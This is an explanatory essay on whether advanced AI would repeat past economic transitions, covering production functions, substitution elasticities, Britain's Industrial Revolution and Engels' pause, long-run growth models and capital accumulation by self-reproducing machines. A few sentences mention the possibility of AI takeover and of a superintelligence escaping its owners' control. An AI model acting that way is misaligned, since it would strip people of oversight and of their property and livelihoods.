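# Will advanced AI follow earlier economic transitions driven by competition and capital accumulation?

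## The question and the economic terms it needs

Economists explain major past economic transitions mostly by a few mechanisms. People saved part of what they produced and turned it into tools, canals, mills and machines. Firms and states with better techniques pulled ahead of their competitors. Useful knowledge accumulated and spread. Human labour stayed scarce through the industrial transition, and wages eventually rose with output. Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to machines that do most or all of the work people now do. Saving, competition and invention might all continue, but labour would no longer be scarce, and it is unclear how much of the old pattern depended on that scarcity.

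In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes three kinds of economy with one equation each. In all three, Y is output, A is the level of technology and F is the way an economy combines its inputs. The economy before industry is Y = A F(T, L), where T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed, and the population grew until an additional worker produced only enough to live on. The industrial economy is Y = A F(K, L), where K is capital. Machines could be added faster than the population grew, so labour became the scarce input, and Korinek estimates that average returns to labour in the advanced countries rose about twentyfold. An economy with AI that matches people at every kind of work is Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is the number of computers and robots that can replace workers. Firms can build more of them whenever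 it is profitable, so Korinek sees no reason for labour to keep its special position.

Most of the dispute is about the step from the second line to the third. It assumes that such machines will exist, that they will replace people completely, and that no fixed input (land again, or energy) will become the new limit. Korinek explicitly makes the first two assumptions to see what would follow.

### Three possible answers

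AI might continue the pattern of electricity and the computer, taking over some tasks, making people better at others and adding a little to growth, while workers move to whatever machines still do badly. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has published a well-known estimate of such a modest effect. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model a modest, a substantial and an extreme future. In the modest one, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a year's output) is 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, only slightly above Acemoglu's figure.

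AI might instead make the same mechanisms run much faster. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken of "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", as quoted in The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare...* (2026). The idea rests on fairly ordinary growth theory. If machines can build more machines without more workers, investment can compound without being limited by a shortage of people.

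AI might instead break the mechanisms. Steven Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue what people want. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes (2025) assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover so that he can make an economic argument at all, but he thinks these assumptions are highly dubious. He mainly expects takeover. In that case machines might go on accumulating and competing, but the rules by which people own things and earn from them would no longer apply.

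The answer can differ by mechanism, even for the same author. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the main models and conclude that accumulation would become a much stronger force once machines can do all of production. They also conclude that labour's share of income would fall towards zero, ending its relative stability in the industrial era.

### Capital, labour and productivity

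A production function gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. The standard one, Y = A F(K, L), has two inputs, capital (K) and labour (L). Capital means produced things that people can own and accumulate, such as machines, buildings, chips and software. Labour means human work.

The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. A better factory layout, for example, raises it. Economists can't observe A directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the growth of capital and of labour (each weighted by its share of income), and call the remainder TFP growth. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, and capital earns a third of all income and labour the rest. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.67, which leaves TFP growth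 of about 1.33%.

Economists normally assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by less, because each worker can only operate so many machines. In the textbook Cobb-Douglas form, Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3), with A set to 1 and one unit of each input to start, a second unit of capital adds 0.26 to output. The next two units together add 0.33, or about 0.16 each. Because of these diminishing returns, saving alone could not keep the industrial economy growing. Eventually the newest machines add too little to pay for replacing the ones that wear out. Continued growth required better technology to make each worker more effective, and Trammell and Korinek note that in the developed world it has done so at roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

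Income is divided among the inputs to production. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns the input's marginal product, which is what the last unit adds to output. An input's factor share is its marginal product times its quantity, divided by total output. Korinek and colleagues put the labour share at 60% today. The economist Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1957 that the labour share and the growth rate of output per person both stay roughly constant over long periods. Economists use these "Kaldor facts" as the benchmark for judging whether AI would depart from past economic patterns.

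### How easily machines replace workers

In the Cobb-Douglas form capital's share stays at one third however much capital there is, which hides the very thing in dispute. A more general form lets the share move. With A set to one, it is

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r).

The weight a sets how much capital matters at the starting point, and r sets how easily one input substitutes for the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), which measures how strongly firms respond to relative prices. If wages rise 1% relative to the rental cost of machines, firms use 2% more machines per worker at an elasticity of 2, and 0.5% more at an elasticity of 0.5. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. When they are complements, a shortage of either limits how much the other can produce. At an elasticity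 of exactly one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

Capital's share of income is aK^r / [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]. If a = 1/3 and K = L = 1, that share is 33%, whatever the elasticity. If capital then grows tenfold while labour stays the same, the effect depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and K^r is 0.1, so capital's share falls to 0.033/0.700, or about 5%. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and K^r is 3.16, so it rises to 1.054/1.721, or about 61%.

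| Elasticity | Output (was 1) | Capital share (was 33%) | Wage (was 0.67) | Return on a unit of capital (was 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 1.36 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.00 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The wage column shows that wages can rise even as labour's share falls. At an elasticity of 2, labour's share drops from 67% to 39%, yet the wage rises by about 72% because total output nearly triples. The extra capital raises the wage in every case except when capital and labour are perfect substitutes, where the wage stays the same.

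The last column shows why growth, as well as distribution, depends on this number. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra capital soon adds almost nothing to output. Output in this example can never pass 1.5, even with a million units of capital, because there is only one unit of labour. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital also falls, but never below one ninth. If people save enough of the proceeds to more than replace the capital that wears out, capital can then keep growing indefinitely without new workers or new ideas. People who think the relevant elasticity is low will therefore expect the scarcity of people to limit how much AI can raise output, while those who think it is high will expect growth to take off and the labour share to shrink.

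Measuring the elasticity does not settle the argument, though. It is at or below one today, according to the evidence Trammell and Korinek rely on, but that evidence comes from machines that could not do most of what workers do, and the claim is that future AI would change the elasticity. Trammell and Korinek therefore define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, and treat whether and when it will arrive as the central question.

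How easily machines can substitute for workers also depends on where in the economy one measures it. Korinek and colleagues assume that a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within a single task, such as reviewing one contract, but that the elasticity across tasks is 0.5. Such an economy can automate one task after another and still behave as in the top row of the table, as long as people still do some of the tasks it needs. Two economists can therefore agree that AI replaces lawyers at contract review but disagree about what happens to growth. The value of 0.5 is an assumption taken from earlier work, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall both above and below one.

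### AGI, superintelligence and the systems of 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work a capable human can do. Definitions differ over physical work. Trammell and Korinek define AGI by cognitive tasks alone. Korinek does the same elsewhere but separately assumes that capable robots follow soon after, while granting that they will probably take longer than five years. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, uses a broader definition, in which AGI makes all economically valuable work feasible with compute (computing power). Byrnes has in mind a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can found companies, do research and learn new skills unaided. These differences matter for the elasticity because if AI can do all desk work but no plumbing, people keep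 a large set of necessary tasks.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. Korinek's third equation treats a machine as an additional worker. A superintelligence could do things that no number of workers could, perhaps including escaping its owners' control, and a production function has no term for such abilities. Economists can use the function to calculate how much income capital earns, but not whether its legal owners can collect that income.

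Present systems fall short of AGI in the sense used here. General-purpose language models and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) now substitute for people in parts of many professions, but robotics has advanced more slowly. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described the labour market effects so far as relatively muted, even though AI use had grown fast. They considered this equally consistent with effects that stay small and with the early stage of something extreme.

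### Who takes part

Growth economists such as Charles Jones of Stanford use the tools above to study output over decades and centuries. A newer and smaller group, which includes Korinek, Restrepo and Philip Trammell, studies the economics of transformative AI, using the same tools to work out what would follow if something like AGI arrived. Alignment researchers such as Byrnes start by asking whether people would stay in control of such systems, and many of them regard the distribution of income as secondary until someone has answered that question. People move between these groups. Jones wrote the 2026 scenarios with Korinek for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and the economist Tom Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

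The largest joint effort so far by economists and AI developers began in September 2025, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, held a conference at Stanford. It led to a volume of sixteen studies, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that leaders of AI companies talk about human-level AI arriving within years, some within fewer than five. The economists were far enough from this view that the organisers asked them to "suspend disbelief" and start from what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in nearly every field and each work 10 to 100 times faster. Agrawal and his co-editors describe this as a move from an economy limited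 by human intelligence to one in which intelligence is abundant.

The organisers asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" about the technology, which suggests that not all of them already believed in it. The chapters are therefore poor evidence of what economists expect, but much better evidence of what they think would follow if the technology arrived. The contributors disagree even on that assumption, so doubt about the technology accounts for only part of the disagreement. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income goes to zero even though people keep some of the work. Charles Jones calculates that it would be worth spending around 16% of GDP a year, in his baseline case, to reduce the risk that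 AI destroys humanity.

By July 2026, ten months after the conference, the public mood had shifted somewhat. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The Decoder lists Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the signatories and notes that the statement uses "may" and "could" throughout. That wording probably helped gather signatures, because someone who gives explosive growth a 5% chance can sign alongside someone who gives it 80%. The list of names therefore shows concern more clearly than it shows agreement about the likely outcome.

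Byrnes has tried to identify where economists' intuitions go wrong, starting from two principles that the historical record supports well. When the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, and labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and the price falls. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that its price stays high and the second implies that it falls. Byrnes answers that both forces keep operating, because making more AGI is profitable while it is expensive, and finding new uses for it is profitable while it is cheap. Supply and demand therefore grow together, and he concludes that the economy would grow by well over 100% a year. This contradicts a third principle, held by most economists, that such growth never happens, and he thinks the three principles cannot all be true.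 But his argument requires every component of AGI, including power plants and robot factories, to expand without meeting a slow step, and Benjamin Jones's bottlenecks are such steps. A reader of the post objected that "high" and "low" are relative to the price of something else, so human labour could become more expensive relative to manufactured goods while becoming cheap relative to everything machines earn.

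In the discussion under Byrnes's *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), an economics professor agreed with his diagnosis, writing that economists tend to assume, without saying so, that AI will always remain a tool in people's hands. Another commenter thought the charge was unfair. He argued that economists, like most academics, simply doubt superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so, and that a growing number of them now work on transformative AI. Byrnes disagreed that timing was the issue. He replied that people plan around what the climate may do in 2100, and that anyone who truly expected superintelligence within fifty years would already be treating it as a central fact about the future.

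## What drove the agricultural and industrial transitions

For thousands of years, farmers stored seed, cleared land and bred draft animals, while merchants undercut one another and states went to war, yet ordinary living standards hardly changed. Capital accumulation and competition are much older than sustained growth, so they can't explain it by themselves. Economic historians still disagree about what else had to change before they led to sustained growth.

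### The Malthusian economy

In 1798, Thomas Malthus gave the usual explanation for the long stagnation. When a better technique raised incomes, the population grew until each family had too little land to live any better than before. The economist Michael Kremer put this into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose land earns a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. Output is then Y = A L^(2/3) T^(1/3), where A is technology, L is population and T is land, and income per person is A (T/L)^(1/3). If a new plough raises A by 10%, income per person also rises by 10%. The population then grows on the same amount of land, and income per person returns to its old level once there are 33% more people (1.1 cubed is 1.33).

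The shift from hunting to farming fits this pattern. In the estimates Kremer uses, world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1. Capital played some part in this. In the discussion under his *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel lists the probable sources of growth in the farming era as clearing land, spreading and breeding crops and animals, accumulating farm capital such as draft animals, and small improvements found through practice. He adds that nomadic groups can't accumulate capital in the same way. Farmers and hunters also competed for the same land.

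Ester Boserup, an economist of agriculture, thought population pressure drove changes in farming, because people adopt more laborious methods only when the old ones no longer feed them. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have slowed invention, but over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. On either view, workers gained little that lasted, because their numbers kept growing.

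### Why Britain industrialised

Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, attributes the Industrial Revolution to relative prices. As Garfinkel summarises the argument, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England also had large, accessible coal reserves. A machine that burned coal and saved labour could therefore be profitable in England but not elsewhere. Employment in trade and manufacturing also raised literacy and numeracy, and by the nineteenth century invention had become self-sustaining.

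Competition favoured whichever machine was cheapest at local wages, which was not always the most advanced one. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen notes that weavers in England and India used similar looms in the 1760s, although English wages were much higher, because nobody had yet built a loom that saved much labour. By the late nineteenth century, Britain and America wove cloth on power looms, while handlooms survived in poorer countries.

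High wages give people a reason to want a machine, but not the knowledge to build one. The economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasizes that knowledge. In his account, earlier inventors often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, so improvements soon ran out. In the eighteenth century, natural philosophers and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew, and each invention then made others easier. Deirdre McCloskey, also an economic historian, emphasizes attitudes instead. She argues that north-western Europeans came to regard trade and innovation as honourable, and that many more people took them up as a result. She is especially doubtful that capital accumulation explains the growth, because people had always saved, and diminishing returns would have stopped them from adding more of the same equipment long before incomes had risen tenfold.

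The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize with Mokyr, described the role of competition more precisely in a 1992 model. A firm that invents a better product takes the market from the incumbent and earns a monopoly profit until another inventor displaces it. The prospect of that profit motivates the research. Competition therefore improves technology as well as determining who sells the goods, although a firm that expects to lose its lead quickly has less reason to invest. The model explains how growth continues once firms do research, but not why this process began in eighteenth-century Britain rather than in an earlier commercial society.

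These explanations are partly compatible. Wages and coal could explain the demand for machines, knowledge could explain the supply, and rivalry could explain how hard inventors worked. The explanations differ on which factor had been missing before industrialisation, and that is hard to test because only one country industrialised without an earlier example to copy.

### How much capital contributed

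Allen has done the growth accounting (the subtraction that yields TFP) for British output per worker, in percentage points a year:

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | 1860–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| From TFP | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| From capital | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| From land | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Growth of the real wage | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.61 |

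Land's contribution is negative because the workforce grew faster than the farmland. From 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions came into use, TFP grew more than output per worker did. Even between 1830 and 1860, capital accounted for only about a third of the rise in output per worker. If growth accounting settled the question, McCloskey would be right that capital accumulation mattered little.

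Allen concludes instead that technical progress was the main driver and capital a necessary complement. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2 in 1810. Industrial jobs were in towns, where each additional worker needed a more or less fixed amount of housing and infrastructure, and most trades did not yet have a machine that could replace a worker. With an elasticity that low, neither better technology nor investment raises output much without the other. Growth accounting, however, adds their contributions as if each could have occurred alone.

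The constant-elasticity formula from the previous section shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the elasticity is 0.2, capital has a weight of one third, and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour. If every worker becomes twice as effective and the capital stock stays the same, output rises by only 28%. The return on capital more than triples, from 0.33 to 1.14, and the wage falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because there is far more effective labour than the existing equipment can use. If the capital stock then doubles too, output and the wage both reach twice their starting levels. The changes were less extreme in Britain, where productivity improved over decades and investment continued throughout. Allen finds that the return on capital there roughly doubled, while the real wage stagnated instead of falling.

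### Engels' pause

Allen called the decades of stagnant wages before 1845 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class that year. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, then recovered by about 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

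Allen explains the end of the pause by the investment of the profits. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about 20% of their profits and landowners about 14% of their rents. A shift of income towards profits therefore raised investment, from roughly 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages grew along with productivity.

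Allen tested this by simulating the economy from 1770 to 1913. He set the parameters using only the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and the simulated wage stagnated and then took off at about the right time. This is real evidence, but mainly about the timing between those two years, because he had fixed the shares for both years and chosen the productivity series so that simulated output would match actual output. The model also fits less closely after 1860, when trade and emigration mattered more.

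Other historians attribute the pause to bad luck, namely poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and then the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these events deserve attention but suspects they were incidental, because a model that leaves them out does well. Gregory Clark denies that there was a pause. In his figures, wages grew faster and output grew more slowly than in the standard series, and workers were the winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing.

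Nicholas Crafts's *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) poses a more serious challenge, using newer data. Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of workers' earnings, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because workers did not mainly consume what they produced. If cloth gets cheaper and bread does not, a weaver's pay can keep pace with the value of the weaver's output and still buy hardly any more food. Crafts also finds that TFP growth was modest, so there was less to share out. Allen had anticipated part of this objection and found that labour's share also fell when measured in current prices, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Both estimates rely on limited data. Allen calculates profits as whatever remains of national output after wages and rents, so an error in any of the three series affects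 capital's share. The slow growth of living standards is therefore better supported than the claim that capitalists took the difference.

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, changed his mind about machinery during the Industrial Revolution. As Krugman recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026), Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that there was little reason to fear for workers. In the third edition of his *Principles*, in 1821, he wrote that replacing labour with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers", and that workers who thought so were not merely prejudiced. Krugman describes this in modern terms as capital-biased technological change, which reduces demand for labour while increasing demand for capital, and can lower wages even as total output rises.

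Ricardo, Malthus and Karl Marx all expected wages to stay flat under capitalism, but Allen points out that their reasons differed. Malthus and Ricardo thought population growth would absorb any gain, while Marx thought labour-saving technology would hold down demand for workers. Their prediction failed in Britain after about 1840, but this is stronger evidence against Malthus's reason than against Marx's. Birth rates eventually fell, so population growth stopped absorbing the gains. Labour-saving machines still left a great deal of work that only people could do, so nobody in the nineteenth century could observe what happens to wages when machines leave little such work.

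### People, ideas and acceleration

Capital plays almost no role in the best-known models of longer periods. Kremer's model adds only one assumption to the Malthusian one, that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size. An idea takes no more work to discover when a million people use it than when ten do, so a larger population produces faster technological progress for everyone. Technology then grows at the rate gL, where g is research productivity per person and L is population. If land's share is one third, population grows at the rate 3gL. The growth rate therefore rises with population, which makes growth faster than exponential.

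Estimates suggest that for most of history, population grew faster as it got larger. It grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 intervals from a million years ago to 1990, Kremer finds that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth.

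Kremer also tests whether larger populations develop more technology by comparing regions that were isolated from each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. When Europeans restored contact after 1492, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if population had no influence, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. But larger landmasses probably also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors had no effect.

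David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modeled the value of world output instead of population in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy raised to some power B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, growth accelerates and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by around 46%. He adds random shocks so that the model produces a spread of possible histories. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, calculates in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*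 that the same model gives a 50% chance of world output growing by 30% a year or more by 2043.

Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that an economy that invests in its own technology is unstable, not as a literal forecast. When he adds natural resources that growth can deplete, the explosion turns into a collapse. He also shows why accumulation alone would not make growth accelerate. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, but if technology doubles too, output quadruples. There is then four times as much to reinvest, so the next round of growth is faster. In Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed rate that investment can't change, so this acceleration never starts.

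In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, rather than as smooth acceleration. In his preferred fit from a May 2000 draft, world output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson estimates in the draft that if a further transition resembled the earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version, he also expects a speed-up of this order but says the data support it only weakly.

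The caution is justified because Hanson's forecast depends heavily on how he combines the periods. His preferred fit, which lets one mode complement or replace another, has an average error of 1.7%. A simple sum of exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but puts the next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. The preferred fit also required growth to speed up in the early twenty-first century, as the economy completed its move to the 6.3-year mode. That has not happened, since by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

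### Objections to the long series

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman agree that growth has accelerated over the very long run, but their findings are not independent, because all three rely largely on population figures that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For most of the period, output estimates are little more than population multiplied by a subsistence income. Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that for most countries the figures before 1500 are hardly better than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from what they believed about the economy, which makes their figures poor evidence about economic growth.

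Kremer considered this problem and argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found, since an undercount in one period makes growth up to the next look too fast. If McEvedy and Jones were guided by a theory, he thinks it was that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off, which would also bias their estimates against his finding. This is a fair defence against random error, but it is weaker if their guesses contain systematic errors that nobody has identified.

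Garfinkel finds almost no evidence that the Industrial Revolution continued an older accelerating trend, and thinks a one-off transition fits at least as well. When he fitted population growth up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments under the post that growth must have been faster after the year 1 than before it. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than the uncertainty about ancient growth allows. His arithmetic seems right to me, but it does not settle whether growth sped up gradually or in jumps.

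When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given all the earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman takes the unexpectedly high output as strong evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past, and in reply to Garfinkel he accepted that acceleration may come in episodes. However, there are very few episodes to learn from. The changes to farming and to industry make two, and Hanson counts a third, the earlier shift from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

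The recent record gives the most reason to doubt that growth will start accelerating again by itself. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 1 took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the following one took more than 20. Growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating much earlier. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) notes that output per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

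Davidson thinks the theory of ideas can explain both the ancient acceleration of economic growth and its modern steadiness. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer produced extra inventors. If new ideas also get harder to find, a steadily growing population produces only steady economic growth. This explanation fits both trends, but Davidson and others developed it after the trends were known, and two such broad trends do little to distinguish it from Garfinkel's one-off transition.

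### What an analogy with AI has to assume

In Korinek's account, land was the scarce input before industrialization, and labour was scarce afterwards. Allen describes a period in between in Britain when capital was scarce relative to what the new technology could use, and capital owners gained while wages stagnated. Investment then relieved that scarcity, and wages rose because the new capital needed workers.

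Anyone who expects AI to hurt workers for a generation and then enrich them, as machinery did, assumes that investment will again create a need for workers. It does so strongly when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is as low as 0.2. If the new capital can do the worker's job, investment no longer creates that need, and the pause in wage growth need never end. W. Arthur Lewis described something close to this in his 1954 model of poor countries, where industry draws on surplus farm labour at a subsistence wage and profits rise until the surplus runs out. Machines that replace workers would act as a similar surplus, but one that firms could keep adding to. Allen rejects Lewis's model for Britain, partly because only 36% of the workforce was in agriculture in 1801, too few to supply such a surplus.

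An analogy between AI and the long acceleration in economic growth depends on a different scarcity, that of people who have ideas. For thousands of years, producing more food supported more people, and therefore more people with ideas, until family size fell. AI could restore this link between output and ideas if economic output could be used to buy more AI researchers. AI would have to do the research itself, including any necessary experiments, and no other input could run short.

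Landowners are one precedent for what happens to the owners of an input that stops being the main constraint. In the shares Allen uses, rent fell from 22% of British income in 1770 to 10% in 1860, but the real rent of an acre rose slowly over the same period. Landowners grew richer despite losing their dominant position, because a growing population needed food. Industry also relied on horses for a time, but no similar demand protected them once engines could do their work.

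## Capital accumulation when machines can replace workers

In Allen's account of Britain, wages recovered because new mills and machines needed workers. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit investment, and saving alone might keep the economy growing. Korinek calls such machines self-reproducing and distinguishes them from self-improving machines, which do the research behind better technology.

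### The accumulation equation

Over a year, the capital stock gains what people invest and loses what wears out. If people save a fraction s of output Y, and a fraction d of capital K wears out, capital changes by sY − dK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth of capital = s × (Y/K) − d

The growth rate of capital is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. Suppose people save 30% of output, a dollar of capital yields 30 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year, which is fairly close to today's world economy. Capital then grows at 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 4% a year, and would double in about 17 years at that rate.

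The rate can't last if labour is essential. In the Cobb-Douglas economy where capital earns a third of income, with the workforce and technology held constant, doubling capital cuts output per unit of capital from 0.30 to 0.19, because the same workers are spread over twice as much equipment. Capital growth slows to 0.7% a year. It stops when capital reaches about 2.4 times its starting level, because all saving then goes into replacing what wears out. By that point output has risen by only 34%. If people saved 60% of income instead of 30%, output would reach 1.9 times its starting level before growth stopped. Industrial economies have kept growing only through better technology.

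Trammell and Korinek model the case where machines can do everything workers do by writing output as Y = AK + BL, where A is what one unit of capital produces and B is what one worker produces. An extra machine no longer makes the existing ones less productive. As capital accumulates, the workers' contribution becomes negligible, output per unit of capital settles at A, and capital grows at sA − d for as long as people keep saving, where s is the share of output saved and d is the depreciation rate. A can also be read as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

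With the earlier numbers, this economy grows at 4% a year indefinitely. Perfect substitution removes the ceiling on growth, but fast growth also requires more saving or more productive machines. If people save half of output, a machine produces twice its own value in a year, and 10% of machines wear out each year, capital grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, or 90% a year. It doubles in about nine months and is 2.5 times as large after a year.

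Most of the difference between 4% and 90% comes from output per unit of capital. If people in the 4% economy saved everything, capital would still grow by only 25% a year, short of the 30% that usually counts as explosive. If people in the 90% economy saved just 30%, capital would grow by 50% a year. A forecast of explosive growth from accumulation alone therefore depends mainly on machines reproducing their own value much faster than today's capital stock, which would take more than three years of total output to replace.

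When the stock of machines grows fast, consumption may grow more slowly. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without workers, but consumer goods still require both capital and labour, combined in the Cobb-Douglas form. If capital's share in those goods is a third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so 90% growth in capital produces 30% growth in consumption. Workers' share of income from consumer goods stays constant. They set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one. If the elasticity in consumer goods were lower, growth in workers' productivity would again limit growth in consumption.

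Without invention, capital accumulation also produces only more of the existing goods. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is the horse. Measured consumption doubles when the number of horses doubles, but no number of horses would make people there as well off as a middle-class American today. A self-reproducing economy could therefore have enormous measured growth but a much smaller gain in welfare.

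### Who would do the saving

With perfect substitution, the interest rate would rise to match the high return on machines. People might respond by saving less, since even a small investment would soon make them rich. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would still be very fast under the usual assumption that each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by the same factor. Suppose that factor is four and people discount the future at 2% a year. In the economy where machines produce twice their value annually, people would choose a saving rate of about 52%, and consumption would grow at 94% a year. Saving would collapse only if the factor kept rising as people got richer.

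The saving rate also depends on who receives the income. People who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income towards owners would tend to raise saving. In some models, the shift tends to lower saving instead, because most of the capital belongs to retirees, who want to spend soon.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) say an economy reaches "breakaway" when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour (AI that does work people used to do) cover all the investment that continued automation requires. Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 35, artificial labour 15 and human workers 50. The owners of capital and artificial labour save 40% of their income and workers save 10%, so owners provide 20 and workers 5. If continued automation requires 22, the economy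 has not reached breakaway, because it still needs some of the workers' savings. Before breakaway, automation can therefore undermine itself by reducing the wages that help fund it.

If another 10 of income moved from workers to the owners of artificial labour, owners would save 24 and the economy would be past breakaway. Edhan and Hellman show that such a shift can push an economy past breakaway even when the extra automation lowers total output. In this example, if output fell to 95, owners receiving 60% of it would still save 22.8.

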